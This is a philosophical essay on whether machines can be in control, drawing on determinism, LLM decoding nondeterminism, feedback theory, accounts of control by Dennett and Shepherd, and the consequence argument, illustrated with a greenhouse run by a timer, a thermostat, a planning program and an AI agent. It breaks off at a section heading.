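# Whether a machine can be in control: control, management and determinism in the debate on machine autonomy

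## The question and the terms it uses

The debate on machine control is about whether a machine can itself be in control of what happens, or whether something else is always in control. To control something means here, roughly, to be able to bring it into the state one aims at and keep it there. The question matters in practice because AI systems now make or share in decisions about such things as driving, medical diagnosis, investment and military targeting (List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). Much of the disagreement arises because philosophers of free will, engineers and researchers who study organisations use the words "determined", "autonomous" and "agent" to mean different things.

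People who deny that machines control anything usually appeal to determinism. They say that a computer's program and present state fix what it does next, which leaves the machine nothing to settle. Others argue that any control belongs to the person who wrote the program, chose its goal and switched it on. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, takes a similar view, describing collaborations in which humans "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the robot does. Another common argument is that the electricity flowing through the chips causes everything the machine does, and that talk of the machine's goals is a convenient fiction. Finally, many people hold that control requires a mind, with beliefs, intentions and perhaps consciousness, and that machines don't have one.

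Apart from these four grounds, some people make the more sweeping claim that nobody, human or machine, controls anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) quotes Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in 1770 that a person is like a swimmer whom the current carries along whether or not he consents. Present-day sceptics about free will hold that we have no more control over an ordinary choice than over a reflex.

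The sweeping claim matters because some of the narrower ones lead to it. A human body consists of cells, none of which has a plan, and nobody chose the upbringing that shaped them. Anyone who denies control to a machine because of its parts or its history has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to people. Only the argument that machines lack minds avoids this problem, because people plainly have minds.

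### Causal determinism and its neighbours

Causal determinism is the thesis that the state of the whole world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* illustrates why the thesis concerns the whole world with the example of Mary, who sees a bright star at night and stays outside a little longer to enjoy it. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix what she would do, because the starlight had not yet entered the solar system. Only the state of a far larger region could have fixed it. Philosophers and physicists disagree on whether the thesis is true, and even on whether anyone could find out. If it is true, it applies to people as well as machines, so it cannot by itself set them apart.

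Determinism is distinct from predictability, though the two are easy to confuse. In 1820, Laplace expressed determinism through an imagined intelligence that knew every force and position and could therefore foresee the entire future, and Karl Popper later defined determinism in terms of prediction. However, chaotic systems magnify tiny differences in their starting state, so an observer with finite powers may be unable to forecast them even where strict laws hold. Parts of a world without strict laws could still be easy to forecast. A correct forecast also does not show that nobody made a choice. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still orders it for his own reasons.

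Fatalism is the belief that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinists need not believe this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people on both sides of the free-will debate widely agree that it is a mistake to infer fatalism from determinism. If determinism is true, choices have earlier causes, but they also have effects. A committee member's hand goes up because she chose to vote yes. If she had not made that choice, her hand would have stayed down, other things being equal. A fatalist about a heated room would expect it to be warm at noon with or without the heater, while a determinist would expect it to be warm because the heater ran.

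Compulsion overrides a person's will, as an irresistible craving does, but a cause need not override anything. For much of the last century, philosophers accused their opponents of confusing the two; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names A. J. Ayer and Daniel Dennett among the accusers. Suppose Ted sees that the football has started, feels thirsty, remembers enjoying other Saturdays and goes to the fridge for a beer. Those events cause him to go, and they are also his reasons for going. The worry returns, however, if one traces the causes back to the state of the world in 1900, over which Ted had no say.

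Compatibilists hold that free choice can exist even if causal determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. List cites a recent survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Some philosophers take neither side because they think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true.

### In what sense a computer is deterministic

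A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. This is a much narrower claim than causal determinism, and neither implies the other. A program could be deterministic on reliable hardware even if physics leaves some events to chance. And in a world of strict laws, a program could still give different answers to the same question if something not listed among its inputs, such as the time on a clock, affects the result. Whether a program is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as input.

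Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The decoder may always take the most probable token, a setting that engineers call greedy decoding or temperature zero, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities. One different draw can change the rest of the text, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens.

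The random draw is less random than it looks. It comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an arithmetic procedure that starts from a number (the seed) and turns out a sequence with no obvious pattern. The same seed always yields the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal accordingly describe one and the same step in two ways. Before anyone sets the state of the generator, the output Y is a sample from a distribution:

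Y ~ D(P(· | S))

Here S is the state of the system, P gives the model's token probabilities in that state, and D is the decoding procedure. Now set the generator's state, R, and hold constant the model, the text it receives, the decoder and the numerical environment. The output becomes an ordinary function of its inputs:

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Holding the numerical environment constant is the hard part. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250. This rounding means that the order of a sum can change its result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order shifts the probabilities slightly. The shift is usually harmless, but it can determine which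 token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run on the same question "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

To measure the effect, they ran four models on twelve hardware set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, and stored numbers in three formats. With the coarsest, a 16-bit format, one small model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. Its accuracy was the same on all twelve when numbers were stored in 32 bits.

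Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects that explanation because the same matrix multiplication repeated on the same chip gives the same answer to the last bit. It attributes the changes to variation in batch size. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The company sent a large model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the computation so that the order of addition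 no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation on this system, and the results of Yuan and colleagues also fit it, since batch size was one of the things they varied. The rewritten computation is slower. In a separate test, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26.

The seed fixes the random draws, a constant order of addition fixes the rounding, and nothing else inside the computation varies. That chatbots answer differently every time is therefore a poor reply to the argument from determinism. A user's answer can depend on which other requests the server is handling, which is a matter of luck for the user. The operator can treat those requests as further input, and the same set of requests produces the same set of answers.

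Tiny numerical differences have larger effects during training, which sets a model's parameters. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model. Two developers who follow the same recipe may therefore end up with systems that behave differently, even if each program is deterministic.

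### Autonomy and AI agents

Operational autonomy is working without outside direction during a task. Moral autonomy is governing oneself by principles one accepts. A washing machine has operational autonomy while it runs a cycle, but nobody credits it with moral autonomy. Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, warns that computer scientists' use of the word does not match the ethical concept, which also includes self-awareness, responsibility and the ability to reflect on one's own actions. He borrows an intermediate notion, behavioural autonomy, from the researcher Ziemke to describe a system that directs its own behaviour by internal states or by goals it has set itself. Such a system must be able to work without outside direction, but many systems that can do this set no goals. An engineer who calls a drone autonomous and a philosopher who denies it may both be right,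 because they may be using the word in different senses.

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and observing the results. In Hydari and Iqbal's account, the program first assembles a text from the goal, the record so far, any stored documents and a list of available tools. The model continues this text. Ordinary software reads the continuation as an action, such as a database query, and carries it out. The result joins the record, and the next round begins. Small differences can grow in this loop. Given the same customer complaint, one run of a support agent might ask a question, another might look up the account, and a third might pass the case to a human. A fixed seed no longer guarantees repetition here, because a web page or a database can change between runs.

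Philosophers often mean more by "agent" than the technical term "AI agent" implies. List uses "intentional agent" only for something that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. Calling a program an AI agent leaves open whether it is an intentional agent in List's sense.

### The greenhouse

One small task can test all these claims. A grower wants to keep the air in a greenhouse at 20 °C using a heater and roof vents. Four systems run the greenhouse in turn.

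The first is a timer. The grower works out how long the heater needs to run on a typical night and sets the timer to turn it on at six in the evening and off at six in the morning. The timer doesn't measure temperature, so it runs the heater for the same twelve hours in a frost and in a mild spell.

In a thermostat, a sensor measures the air temperature, and a switch turns the heater on when the reading falls below 19.5 °C and off when it rises above 20.5 °C. The thermostat doesn't record past temperatures or forecast future ones.

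The next system is a planning program that has a weather model and equations for how fast the greenhouse gains and loses heat, as well as the sensor readings. Every hour it takes fresh readings and calculates what the temperature would be over the coming day under many schedules for the heater and vents. It selects the schedule that stays closest to 20 °C for a reasonable amount of fuel, and carries out the first hour of it. If the forecast shows a cold front at midnight, the program may turn on the heater at ten.

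Last, the grower hands the greenhouse to an AI agent, tells it to keep the temperature at 20 °C for a year, and gives it a budget of €10,000. The agent can operate the heater and vents, read forecasts and fuel prices, send emails, make payments and hire contractors. When the heater starts to fail in November, the agent's next output might be a message asking three heating firms for quotations. A few rounds later, it might pay one of them and check the temperature log after the repair. It might instead spend part of the budget on insulation in the summer to burn less fuel in the winter. Some of this work depends on people, who can turn the job down, do it badly or suggest something better.

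The grower chose 20 °C in all four cases. In a week of steady, typical weather, a thermometer on the bench might show much the same reading in each.

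## What it is for one thing to control another

A steady 20 °C on the greenhouse bench does not show that anything is controlling the temperature. Under the timer, the reading may be right only because the weather happens to suit the schedule. We can find out what each system controls only by asking what it would do if the weather changed. The main accounts of control try to make this idea precise.

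### Causing and controlling

Anything that controls a thing also affects it, but most causes control nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett separates the two with examples of ballistic trajectories and remote control in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019). A bullet is ballistic, which means that once it leaves the barrel, its speed, gravity and the wind determine where it lands. If the target steps aside, the bullet still flies to where the target was. A guided missile has a sensor that repeatedly measures the target's direction during flight. When the target drifts from the centre of the sensor's view, the fins turn the missile back towards it, so the missile can still hit if the target swerves or a gust blows the missile off course. Firing the gun causes the bullet's hit as surely as the launch causes the missile's, but only the missile is steered during its flight.

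Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984). Gentry, in *Extended Control Systems*, quotes the definition from a later edition: A controls B if and only if A is able to move B "into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants B to be in". The states need only be in B's "normal range", so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. But A must be able to produce "whichever" of those states it wants. If a car radio is stuck on one station, a driver who enjoys that station still doesn't control the radio, because she would hear the same thing if she wanted another. Dennett says that when A wants a state and has no way to produce it, A to that extent does not control B. According to Gentry, Dennett did not mean "wants" to cover only human desires. Gentry suggests speaking of goals instead.

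The range of states matters as much as the means of reaching them. In engineering, a thing's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move or vary; a robot's arm might have one or five. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), Dennett called a degree of freedom "an opportunity for control". The greenhouse offers two, the heater and the vents. The thermostat operates only the heater, so on a hot afternoon it can only leave the heater off.

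### The feedback loop

The missile and the thermostat both work by feedback, which is information about the thing being controlled that reaches the controller in time to change what it does next. A feedback loop needs a variable to control, such as the air temperature, and a sensor to measure it. It needs a reference value, or set-point, which here is 20 °C. It also needs a way to affect the variable and a rule of correction for choosing the action that tends to shrink the gap between the sensor's reading and the set-point.

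For the thermostat, the gap or error *e* is the reference value *r* minus the reading *y*:

e = r − y

The thermostat's two switching points correspond to errors of 0.5 and −0.5, and between them the heater stays as it was. Suppose someone leaves the greenhouse door open and the air cools to 19.3 °C. The error is now 0.7, so the heater comes on and the air warms until the reading passes 20.5 °C. The thermostat has no information about the door and needs none, because it responds to the error whatever the cause. But it can respond only once there is an error, whereas the planning program can act on a forecast and then use its hourly readings to correct for the forecast's mistakes.

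Engineers call a device open-loop if it receives no information about its results and closed-loop if it does. Gentry's example of an open-loop device is an ordinary toaster, which heats until its timer runs out, however dark the bread is. It would be closed-loop if it had a sensor for the bread's colour. He also describes a faster loop than the thermostat's, the autofocus in many cameras. A small mirror sends light to a sensor, and when the subject is out of focus, the light arrives as two separate images. The camera calculates how far apart they are and sends a correction to the lens, repeating this until the images coincide.

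Almost any physical process responds to something, so responding is not enough for control. In *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, Winning takes one further condition from Donald MacKay's 1960s writing on cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals). In a control system, the input determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. The current in the thermostat's sensor is tiny, but it determines when a much larger supply of fuel burns. Winning adds that the system's effect must be systematically related to the condition it detects. A switch that turned the heater on and off haphazardly would not be controlling anything, even though it governed a large supply of energy, because it would lack this relation.

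### From causal power to repeatable success

Dennett's definition doesn't specify how reliably A must succeed. *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) approaches this question through Frankie, a baseball player so bad that at practice he hits the tee more often than the ball. After a film convinces him that he only needs to believe in himself, he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and swings hard. The ball lands just beyond the fence. Frankie's intention caused exactly what he intended, and in Shepherd's terms he had perfect causal potency in those circumstances, but he had almost no control over where the ball went.

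Frankie lacks the ability to do it again when things differ a little. Shepherd holds the intention fixed and varies the rest. The pitch might come in one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or Frankie's muscles might be slightly more tired. An agent's degree of control is her success rate across a large and well-selected set of such possible circumstances, in all of which she tries to carry out the intention. With *L* for how close a result must come to count as a success and *C* for the set of circumstances, the definition amounts to this:

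degree of control = (cases in C that reach L) ÷ (all cases in C)

Shepherd illustrates degrees of control with Bill, who aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the tolerance. Shepherd doubts that Bill also has a total amount of control, of which these figures are only samples. He thinks that when people say one player has more control than another, they rely on unstated assumptions about normal conditions.

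Whether something is under control depends on the period of time one considers. Nobody controls a dart or a bullet during its flight. But Bill has some control over where his darts land, because he adjusts his stance, grip and arm to the distance and to how tired he is before he throws, and sees where each dart lands before he throws the next. Similarly, a good marksman with a rifle has a high degree of control over whether the bullet hits the target, provided the target keeps still.

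An agent can also succeed by the wrong route. Shepherd borrows the case of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. In a case from Donald Davidson, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise starts a herd of pigs that tramples the enemy to death. Philosophers call such causal routes deviant. To rule them out, Shepherd proposes that an agent exercises control on a given occasion only if her behaviour comes close to the plan, the result falls within her normal range, and the causes that produced the result are among those that normally produce her successes. Both cases fail the last condition, because a shaking hand or a stampede would rarely bring about the intended result again.

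Becky wants to put a basketball through the hoop without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim and drops in after a freak bounce, while another comes closer to what she planned but rolls out. Shepherd denies that she exercised more control in the shot that scored, since the bounce was not her doing. Some readers of his drafts resisted this consequence of his account.

Shepherd first defines control relative to an intention, which he treats as a plan. This makes people hard to compare, because a professional darts player's plan for hitting the triple twenty is more detailed than an amateur's. He therefore adds a version based on success at a goal that both could have. This version also suits machines better, though it still refers to trying, and philosophers disagree about whether control requires intentions.

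### Which circumstances count

Shepherd classifies circumstances in two ways. Control is "hot" when the agent has fears or desires that get in the way, and "cold" when she has none. For example, Nic, a basketball player, makes 91% of his free throws. But he has just missed three in a row, and when the game depends on his next shot and the crowd is screaming, he misses again. His hot control is much worse than his average. Control is "narrow" when we vary only the agent's own condition, such as attention and fatigue, and "wide" when we also vary the surroundings. An amateur darts player may do well with his own darts in his own pub and badly anywhere else, while a professional does well in most places.

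The greenhouse example shows how much the choice can matter. The following invented scores count the days out of 100 on which the air stays within the stated distance of 20 °C from midnight to midnight. The faulty sensor reads 3 °C too high.

| System | Typical days, within 1 °C | Days from the whole year, within 1 °C | Days from the whole year, within 3 °C | Typical days with a faulty sensor, within 1 °C |
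|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 90 | 20 | 45 | 90 |
| Thermostat | 96 | 60 | 75 | 0 |
| Planning program | 98 | 90 | 97 | 0 |

On typical days the three perform almost equally well, and even the timer has a high degree of control by Shepherd's definition, which doesn't require feedback. Feedback helps only when conditions vary, and the timer falls far behind once the test includes frosts and warm spells. The thermostat then fails on days when the sun overheats the greenhouse, because it can't open a vent. This is an example of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. With the faulty sensor, the thermostat and the planning program both hold the air at about 17 °C, and the timer does better because it has no sensor.

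The AI agent needs a different test because its task lasts a year. One could imagine 100 years, including some in which the heater breaks down, fuel prices double or a contractor fails to turn up, and count those in which the greenhouse stays warm within the budget. If the heater broke in November, the thermostat would keep sending it on and off signals until spring.

For Shepherd, a set of circumstances is well-selected if it gives an interesting measure of control. The set must be large, because two swings would show little about how lucky Frankie was, and one must settle in a principled way what abilities and tools the agent has. The choice of circumstances still depends a good deal on the purposes of whoever is measuring. Hard frosts matter to a grower in the mountains, for example, but much less to one on a mild coast. Once someone has specified the goal, the tolerance and the circumstances,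 the success rate is a matter of fact, so control is not a matter of opinion. But a bare claim that a machine is, or isn't, in control conveys very little, since a salesman could truthfully give the planning program 98 out of 100 and a critic could truthfully give it 0.

A success rate also ignores the size of a miss. Mindreadings' *Behavioral Control*, an online demonstration in which the user plays a sheepdog, instead measures control by the root-mean-square deviation from the reference value, which is the square root of the average squared error. If the reference value is 20 °C, one system might give readings of 19, 20, 21 and 24 °C, and another 18, 18, 22 and 22 °C. With a tolerance of 1 °C, the first system succeeds three times out of four and the second never does. But the second is slightly better by root-mean-square deviation, at 2.0 °C compared with about 2.1 °C for the first. The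 grower should prefer the second system if a single hot afternoon would kill the seedlings.

### Closed-ended and open-ended control

A thermostat and a skilled gardener might both score 96, although they exercise control in very different ways. Winning describes this difference as one between closed-ended and open-ended control. In closed-ended control, the possible inputs and outputs form a closed set, and a definite rule leads from one to the other. In open-ended control, the controller can select whatever means are appropriate because they are appropriate, over a range of situations that nobody could list in advance. Winning thinks people usually mean open-ended control when they ask whether a human is in control of something.

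Winning draws the distinction to decide what a mechanistic explanation may include. Such an explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts and their operations. A biologist can help explain respiration by saying that the enzyme fumarase reacts with fumaric acid, but not by saying that fumarase does whatever would best help respiration. The second claim credits a molecule with something like practical wisdom and leaves that wisdom unexplained. Winning concludes that mechanistic explanations can include control only if the control is closed-ended.

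The timer doesn't have even closed-ended control of the temperature, because it receives no information about the temperature. It resembles Winning's example of an electric fan, whose operation he calls "ballistic" because its fixed structure carries it through a predictable sequence. The thermostat clearly has closed-ended control, and its rule fits into one sentence. The planning program also has closed-ended control, even though no one could write out all its possible responses. It always uses a fixed calculation to turn temperatures and forecasts into settings for the heater and vents. If someone leaves the door open, it can turn up the heater, but it can't ask anyone to shut the door.

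The AI agent comes closest to open-ended control. It can read a contractor's excuse, news of a fuel tax or a note about a broken hinge, and it can respond by asking other people for help. The grower could best predict its behaviour by working out what would keep the greenhouse warm within the budget. That prediction might fail, because the agent might send emails that aren't sensible. Only tests over many kinds of trouble could show how reliably it picks suitable means.

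One can treat a language model's output as an ordinary function of its inputs, as Hydari and Iqbal's second equation does. That looks like a fixed relation between input and output, which would make the agent's control closed-ended. If causal determinism is true, the same might hold for a human brain, and then nobody would have open-ended control. Winning's wording suggests this reading when he says that open-ended control "defies characterization" in terms of a well-defined input–output relation. However, his main concern is with what explains a system's behaviour. On that reading, the same system can count as both closed-ended and open-ended. An engineer who traces the calculation treats the agent as closed-ended, while a grower who relies on it to find a suitable repair firm treats it as open-ended.

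### Hard cases

A river shapes its bed but does not control it. It has something like feedback, because water speeds up where sediment narrows the channel and may wash the sediment away, so the channel tends to recover its width. But the river has no reference value. The channel returns to whatever width the present flow and sediment produce, and if the flow changes permanently, nothing works to restore the old width. The river also fails MacKay's condition, because the moving water supplies the energy for the cutting and does not merely direct a larger supply. By contrast, an engineer who watches a gauge and opens a sluice gate to hold the water at a chosen depth controls that depth.

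A message that changes someone's mind is harder to classify, since a few words can have large effects while using almost no energy. In *Why Dennett is Still Wrong About Free Will*, Miessler reports four cases that Dennett uses. A doctor gives good advice about heart health, a fact on a cereal packet leads to a healthier choice, a picture of a beautiful woman on the packet tempts a shopper, and a brain implant compels someone to buy the cereal. Dennett holds that all four are causes, but that being caused to act differs from being controlled. Miessler finds this curious coming from a determinist, and asks whether we are then supposed to control our actions on some occasions and not on others.

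The definitions imply, without contradiction, that even if every event has earlier causes, only some of those causes belong to an arrangement in which one thing can steer another towards a goal. The doctor cannot put her patient into whichever state she likes, because he will probably ignore her advice if he has a good reason to. Someone who could operate the implant at will, making the shopper buy the cereal one day and leave it the next, would meet Dennett's definition. The cereal packet has no goal and controls nobody, although the firm that printed it may have some control over how much cereal it sells. A persuader who watches each reaction and keeps changing the argument until the listener gives in is closer to the guided missile, and Shepherd's success rate would measure how much control the persuader has. Whether the distant past controls people, as well as causing what they do, is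 a separate question.

The thermostat passes most of these tests. It can bring the air to 20 °C and keep it there through a range of disturbances, and it would bring the air to 18 °C if someone turned the dial. Gentry argues that a device of this kind also satisfies Shepherd's conditions if we replace "intention" with "goal (or derived intention)". His example is a camera's autofocus, which moves the lens towards a definite result, does so for runners at many distances and speeds, and uses information about the lens's current state. He adds that the photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on, while the autofocus controls the lens. By the same reasoning, the grower can control the thermostat while the thermostat controls the temperature.

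Many people will feel that an account of control is wrong if it implies that a thermostat is in control of anything. On such an account, a toilet cistern that refills to a set level would also be a controller, and so would countless living cells. If control is that common, we seem to learn nothing worth knowing by proving that an AI system has it. A definition could exclude thermostats, as the research poster *Control* does by requiring that an agent's pro-attitudes (favourable attitudes such as intentions) cause the outcome and make it probable. But we would then need another word for what a thermostat does and a timer doesn't.

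The usual reply is that control comes in degrees. In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) says much the same of autonomy, by which he means self-control. Bacteria, oak trees and ants have a simple form of it that requires sensitivity to their surroundings but nothing like consciousness. According to the poster, control over an object can vary in three ways: how reliably the controller produces the result, how fine its adjustments are, and how many states of affairs it controls. A tightrope walker does well in all three. The thermostat is reliable in ordinary weather, but it can only switch the heater on or off, and it controls a single temperature. The AI agent could affect far more, including who repairs the heater and how much money is left in the summer, though perhaps less reliably.

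This reply rebuts the charge that the accounts treat a thermostat and a person alike, but it doesn't put all controllers on one scale. The thermostat's 96 out of 100 is far higher than Bill's 11, but that doesn't show that it has more control than a darts player, because the two figures measure success at different tasks under different conditions. Anyone who says that AI systems have only a low degree of control must therefore specify over what and in which circumstances.

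### Whether control needs indeterminism

None of these accounts requires anything to happen by chance. Dennett says that autonomy, understood as self-control, is "independent of both determinism and indeterminism". His definition refers to what A *can* do, and an incompatibilist may object that in a deterministic world A can do only what it actually does. But the thermostat can produce 18 °C as well as 20 °C in the sense that a different dial setting would produce a different temperature, which is compatible with strict laws. This leaves open whether that sense of "can" is enough for human freedom.

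Shepherd's success rates don't require chance. Bill hits the bullseye in only 11 cases out of 100, but the cases all differ. The exact starting position of arm, dart and air could determine where the dart lands in each case, with 11 of the 100 positions leading to the bullseye. Shepherd states that he makes no assumptions about determinism. He also holds that if a player makes one free throw and misses another through mere noise, with no relevant difference in how he threw, he exercised no more control in the first than in the second. The probabilities in the poster's definition need not imply chance in nature either, because one can read them as describing how often an intention of that kind succeeds in conditions of that kind.

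Winning's closed-ended control can be deterministic or probabilistic, so long as any probabilities are fixed and do not depend on what would be appropriate. Open-ended control requires a controller to respond to what is appropriate, and chance does not help it do so. If the grower's thermostat ignored the reading one time in ten and acted on a coin toss instead, its behaviour would be less determined, and the greenhouse would stray from 20 °C more often.

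## Whether anything can be in control if everything is determined

A thermostat can hold a greenhouse at 20 °C even if strict laws fix everything that happens. Many philosophers would accept this and still deny that anyone in such a world is really in control, because nobody in it could have acted differently. Peter van Inwagen gave this worry its most influential form, the consequence argument, in a 1975 paper and later in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

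### The consequence argument

The argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events long before we were born. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

The 1975 paper, part of which the teaching page *Extract 4* (2011) reproduces, concerns a man called J and whether he could have raised his hand at a certain moment. Suppose J kept his hand down, and let P be the statement that he did. H describes the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, and L states all the laws of nature. In his book, van Inwagen puts N in front of a statement to mean that it is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. The sign □ means "it is logically necessary that". Slightly shortened, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs as follows:

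1. □((H and L) → P). Determinism: the past and the laws together guarantee that J's hand stays down.
2. N(H → (L → P)). This restates the guarantee and adds that no one has a choice about what is logically necessary.
3. N H. No one has a choice about the remote past.
4. N(L → P). This follows from the two lines above.
5. N L. No one has a choice about the laws of nature.
6. N P. No one, including J, had a choice about whether his hand stayed down.

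Lines 4 and 6 depend on a rule that van Inwagen calls Beta: from N p and N(p → q), infer N q. In his example, written before 2000, no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes in 2000, or about the fact that if it does, all life on Earth ends that year. It seems to follow that no one has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends that year.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta is invalid. If the rule held, then whenever no one had a choice about either of two facts, no one would have a choice about the two together. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, though somebody could have. No one had a choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed on neither side, because tossing it would have made it land on one of them. Van Inwagen conceded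 the point and repaired his argument by redefining N p to mean that p is true and that nobody has ever been able to act in such a way that p might then have been false. Under this definition the coin is no longer a counterexample, because someone could have tossed it and it might then have landed heads.

Some compatibilists object to Beta for a different reason. They take "J is able to raise his hand" to mean "if J tried to raise his hand, he would". J could not change the past or the laws by trying, but he could raise his hand by trying, so on this reading the premises are true and the conclusion is false. This analysis seems too generous, because a man terrified of spiders might pick one up if he tried, yet be unable to bring himself to try. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, try to repair it by requiring that a free action also cohere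 with the agent's personality. Incompatibilists reply that Beta is more plausible than any analysis of this sort.

The most important objection, made by David Lewis in 1981, concerns the fixed past and the fixed laws. Lewis grants that if determinism is true and J had raised his hand, either the past or the laws would have been different. But he argues that J could have been able to raise his hand without being able to *cause* the past or the laws to be different. Only the ability to cause such a difference is incredible, and a compatibilist doesn't need to claim that J has it.

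On Lewis's theory, if J had decided differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the decision, when a tiny departure from the actual laws would have let events diverge. Philosophers who prefer to hold the laws constant must say that history would have been slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. According to *The Explanatory Power of Local Miracle Compatibilism*, Lewis takes it for granted that we can raise our arms and can't jump over buildings. He only wants to show that believing we can raise our arms doesn't commit us to magic, and he doesn't try to explain why we have one ability and lack the other.

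Lewis succeeds in that, but incompatibilists can still object that even the milder ability is hard to believe in. It is natural to think that we can do only what the past and the laws, exactly as they are, allow. Anyone who thinks this will conclude that J could not have raised his hand, and Lewis has no argument that forces them to think otherwise.

### The same argument for a planning program

Suppose the forecast is mild and the planning program leaves the heater off at ten. If P is now the statement that the heater stays off, the same argument applies unchanged. Its conclusion is that no one, including the program and the grower, had a choice about the heater staying off.

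People who deny that machines control anything usually have a narrower argument in mind. They say that a program's code and inputs fix its output, and that the program chose neither. This argument doesn't require the world outside the program to be deterministic. It replaces the fixed past and the fixed laws with the code and inputs, but this makes its premises weaker. Somebody did choose the code, so the argument can claim at most that the program had no choice about it. It can then conclude only that the program had no choice about the heater, though its programmer may have had one.

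The program also helps cause its own inputs. The temperature at ten depends partly on how the program set the heater at nine. To find inputs it had no part in causing, one has to go back to when the grower switched it on, or count only things like the weather. The argument can start from those inputs, much as the argument about J starts before his birth.

Lewis's distinction is easier to accept for the program than for J. If the program had turned the heater on at ten, the forecast would have been colder, because the program turns the heater on in response to colder forecasts. Nobody infers that the program can change the forecast, let alone the weather. The program was able to turn the heater on, but would have done so only if the forecast, which it does not control, had been different. An engineer who wants to know whether the program can protect the seedlings will test it with other forecasts,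 because repeating the same one would not tell her. The ability is therefore of interest to her even if, as a critic may say, only one output was ever possible with this forecast and this code.

Even if the consequence argument is sound, it threatens only the power to have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances, which may or may not be part of being in control. It doesn't change Shepherd's success rates, because they cover many different circumstances.

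### Whether the past controls us

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from determinism, that the past is in control. They argue that the past and the laws of nature fix what J does, and that whatever fixes what a thing does controls it, so the past controls J.

Dennett argues that the past can fix what J does without controlling him. In *Elbow Room* he compares the past to NASA engineers whose spacecraft has drifted out of reach. Sunlight reflected from the Earth still falls on the craft, so a causal link remains, but the engineers get no information back and can't correct its course. The past is in an even worse position, because no information about J travels back to 1900, nothing there could make an adjustment if he behaved unexpectedly, and nothing there wanted his hand to stay down. The past therefore doesn't meet Dennett's definition of control, which requires a controller that can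 bring about whichever state it wants.

The past's lack of aims matters more here than its lack of feedback. A marksman can't steer a bullet in flight, but he still controls where it lands because he aimed it, whereas the past had no aim. If a being with foresight had arranged the past to produce J's act, Dennett's reply would be much weaker. Manipulation arguments use such cases, and they are relevant to machines because machines have makers.

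Dennett's reply also doesn't establish that J is in control. An avalanche has no aims either, and a skier swept away by one isn't in control of where she goes. The difference between J and the skier must lie in J. In a lecture, Dennett (2019) describes a thought experiment with Keith Frankish that starts from a remote-controlled drone. The pilot's control depends on feedback on the effects of every push of the joystick. Dennett and Frankish then imagine moving the pilot's work on board, step by step, until no agent but the drone controls it. This transfer doesn't require breaking the laws of nature. The on-board system takes over control because it now receives the information and makes the corrections, as J's nervous system does for his arm.

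### Control without alternatives

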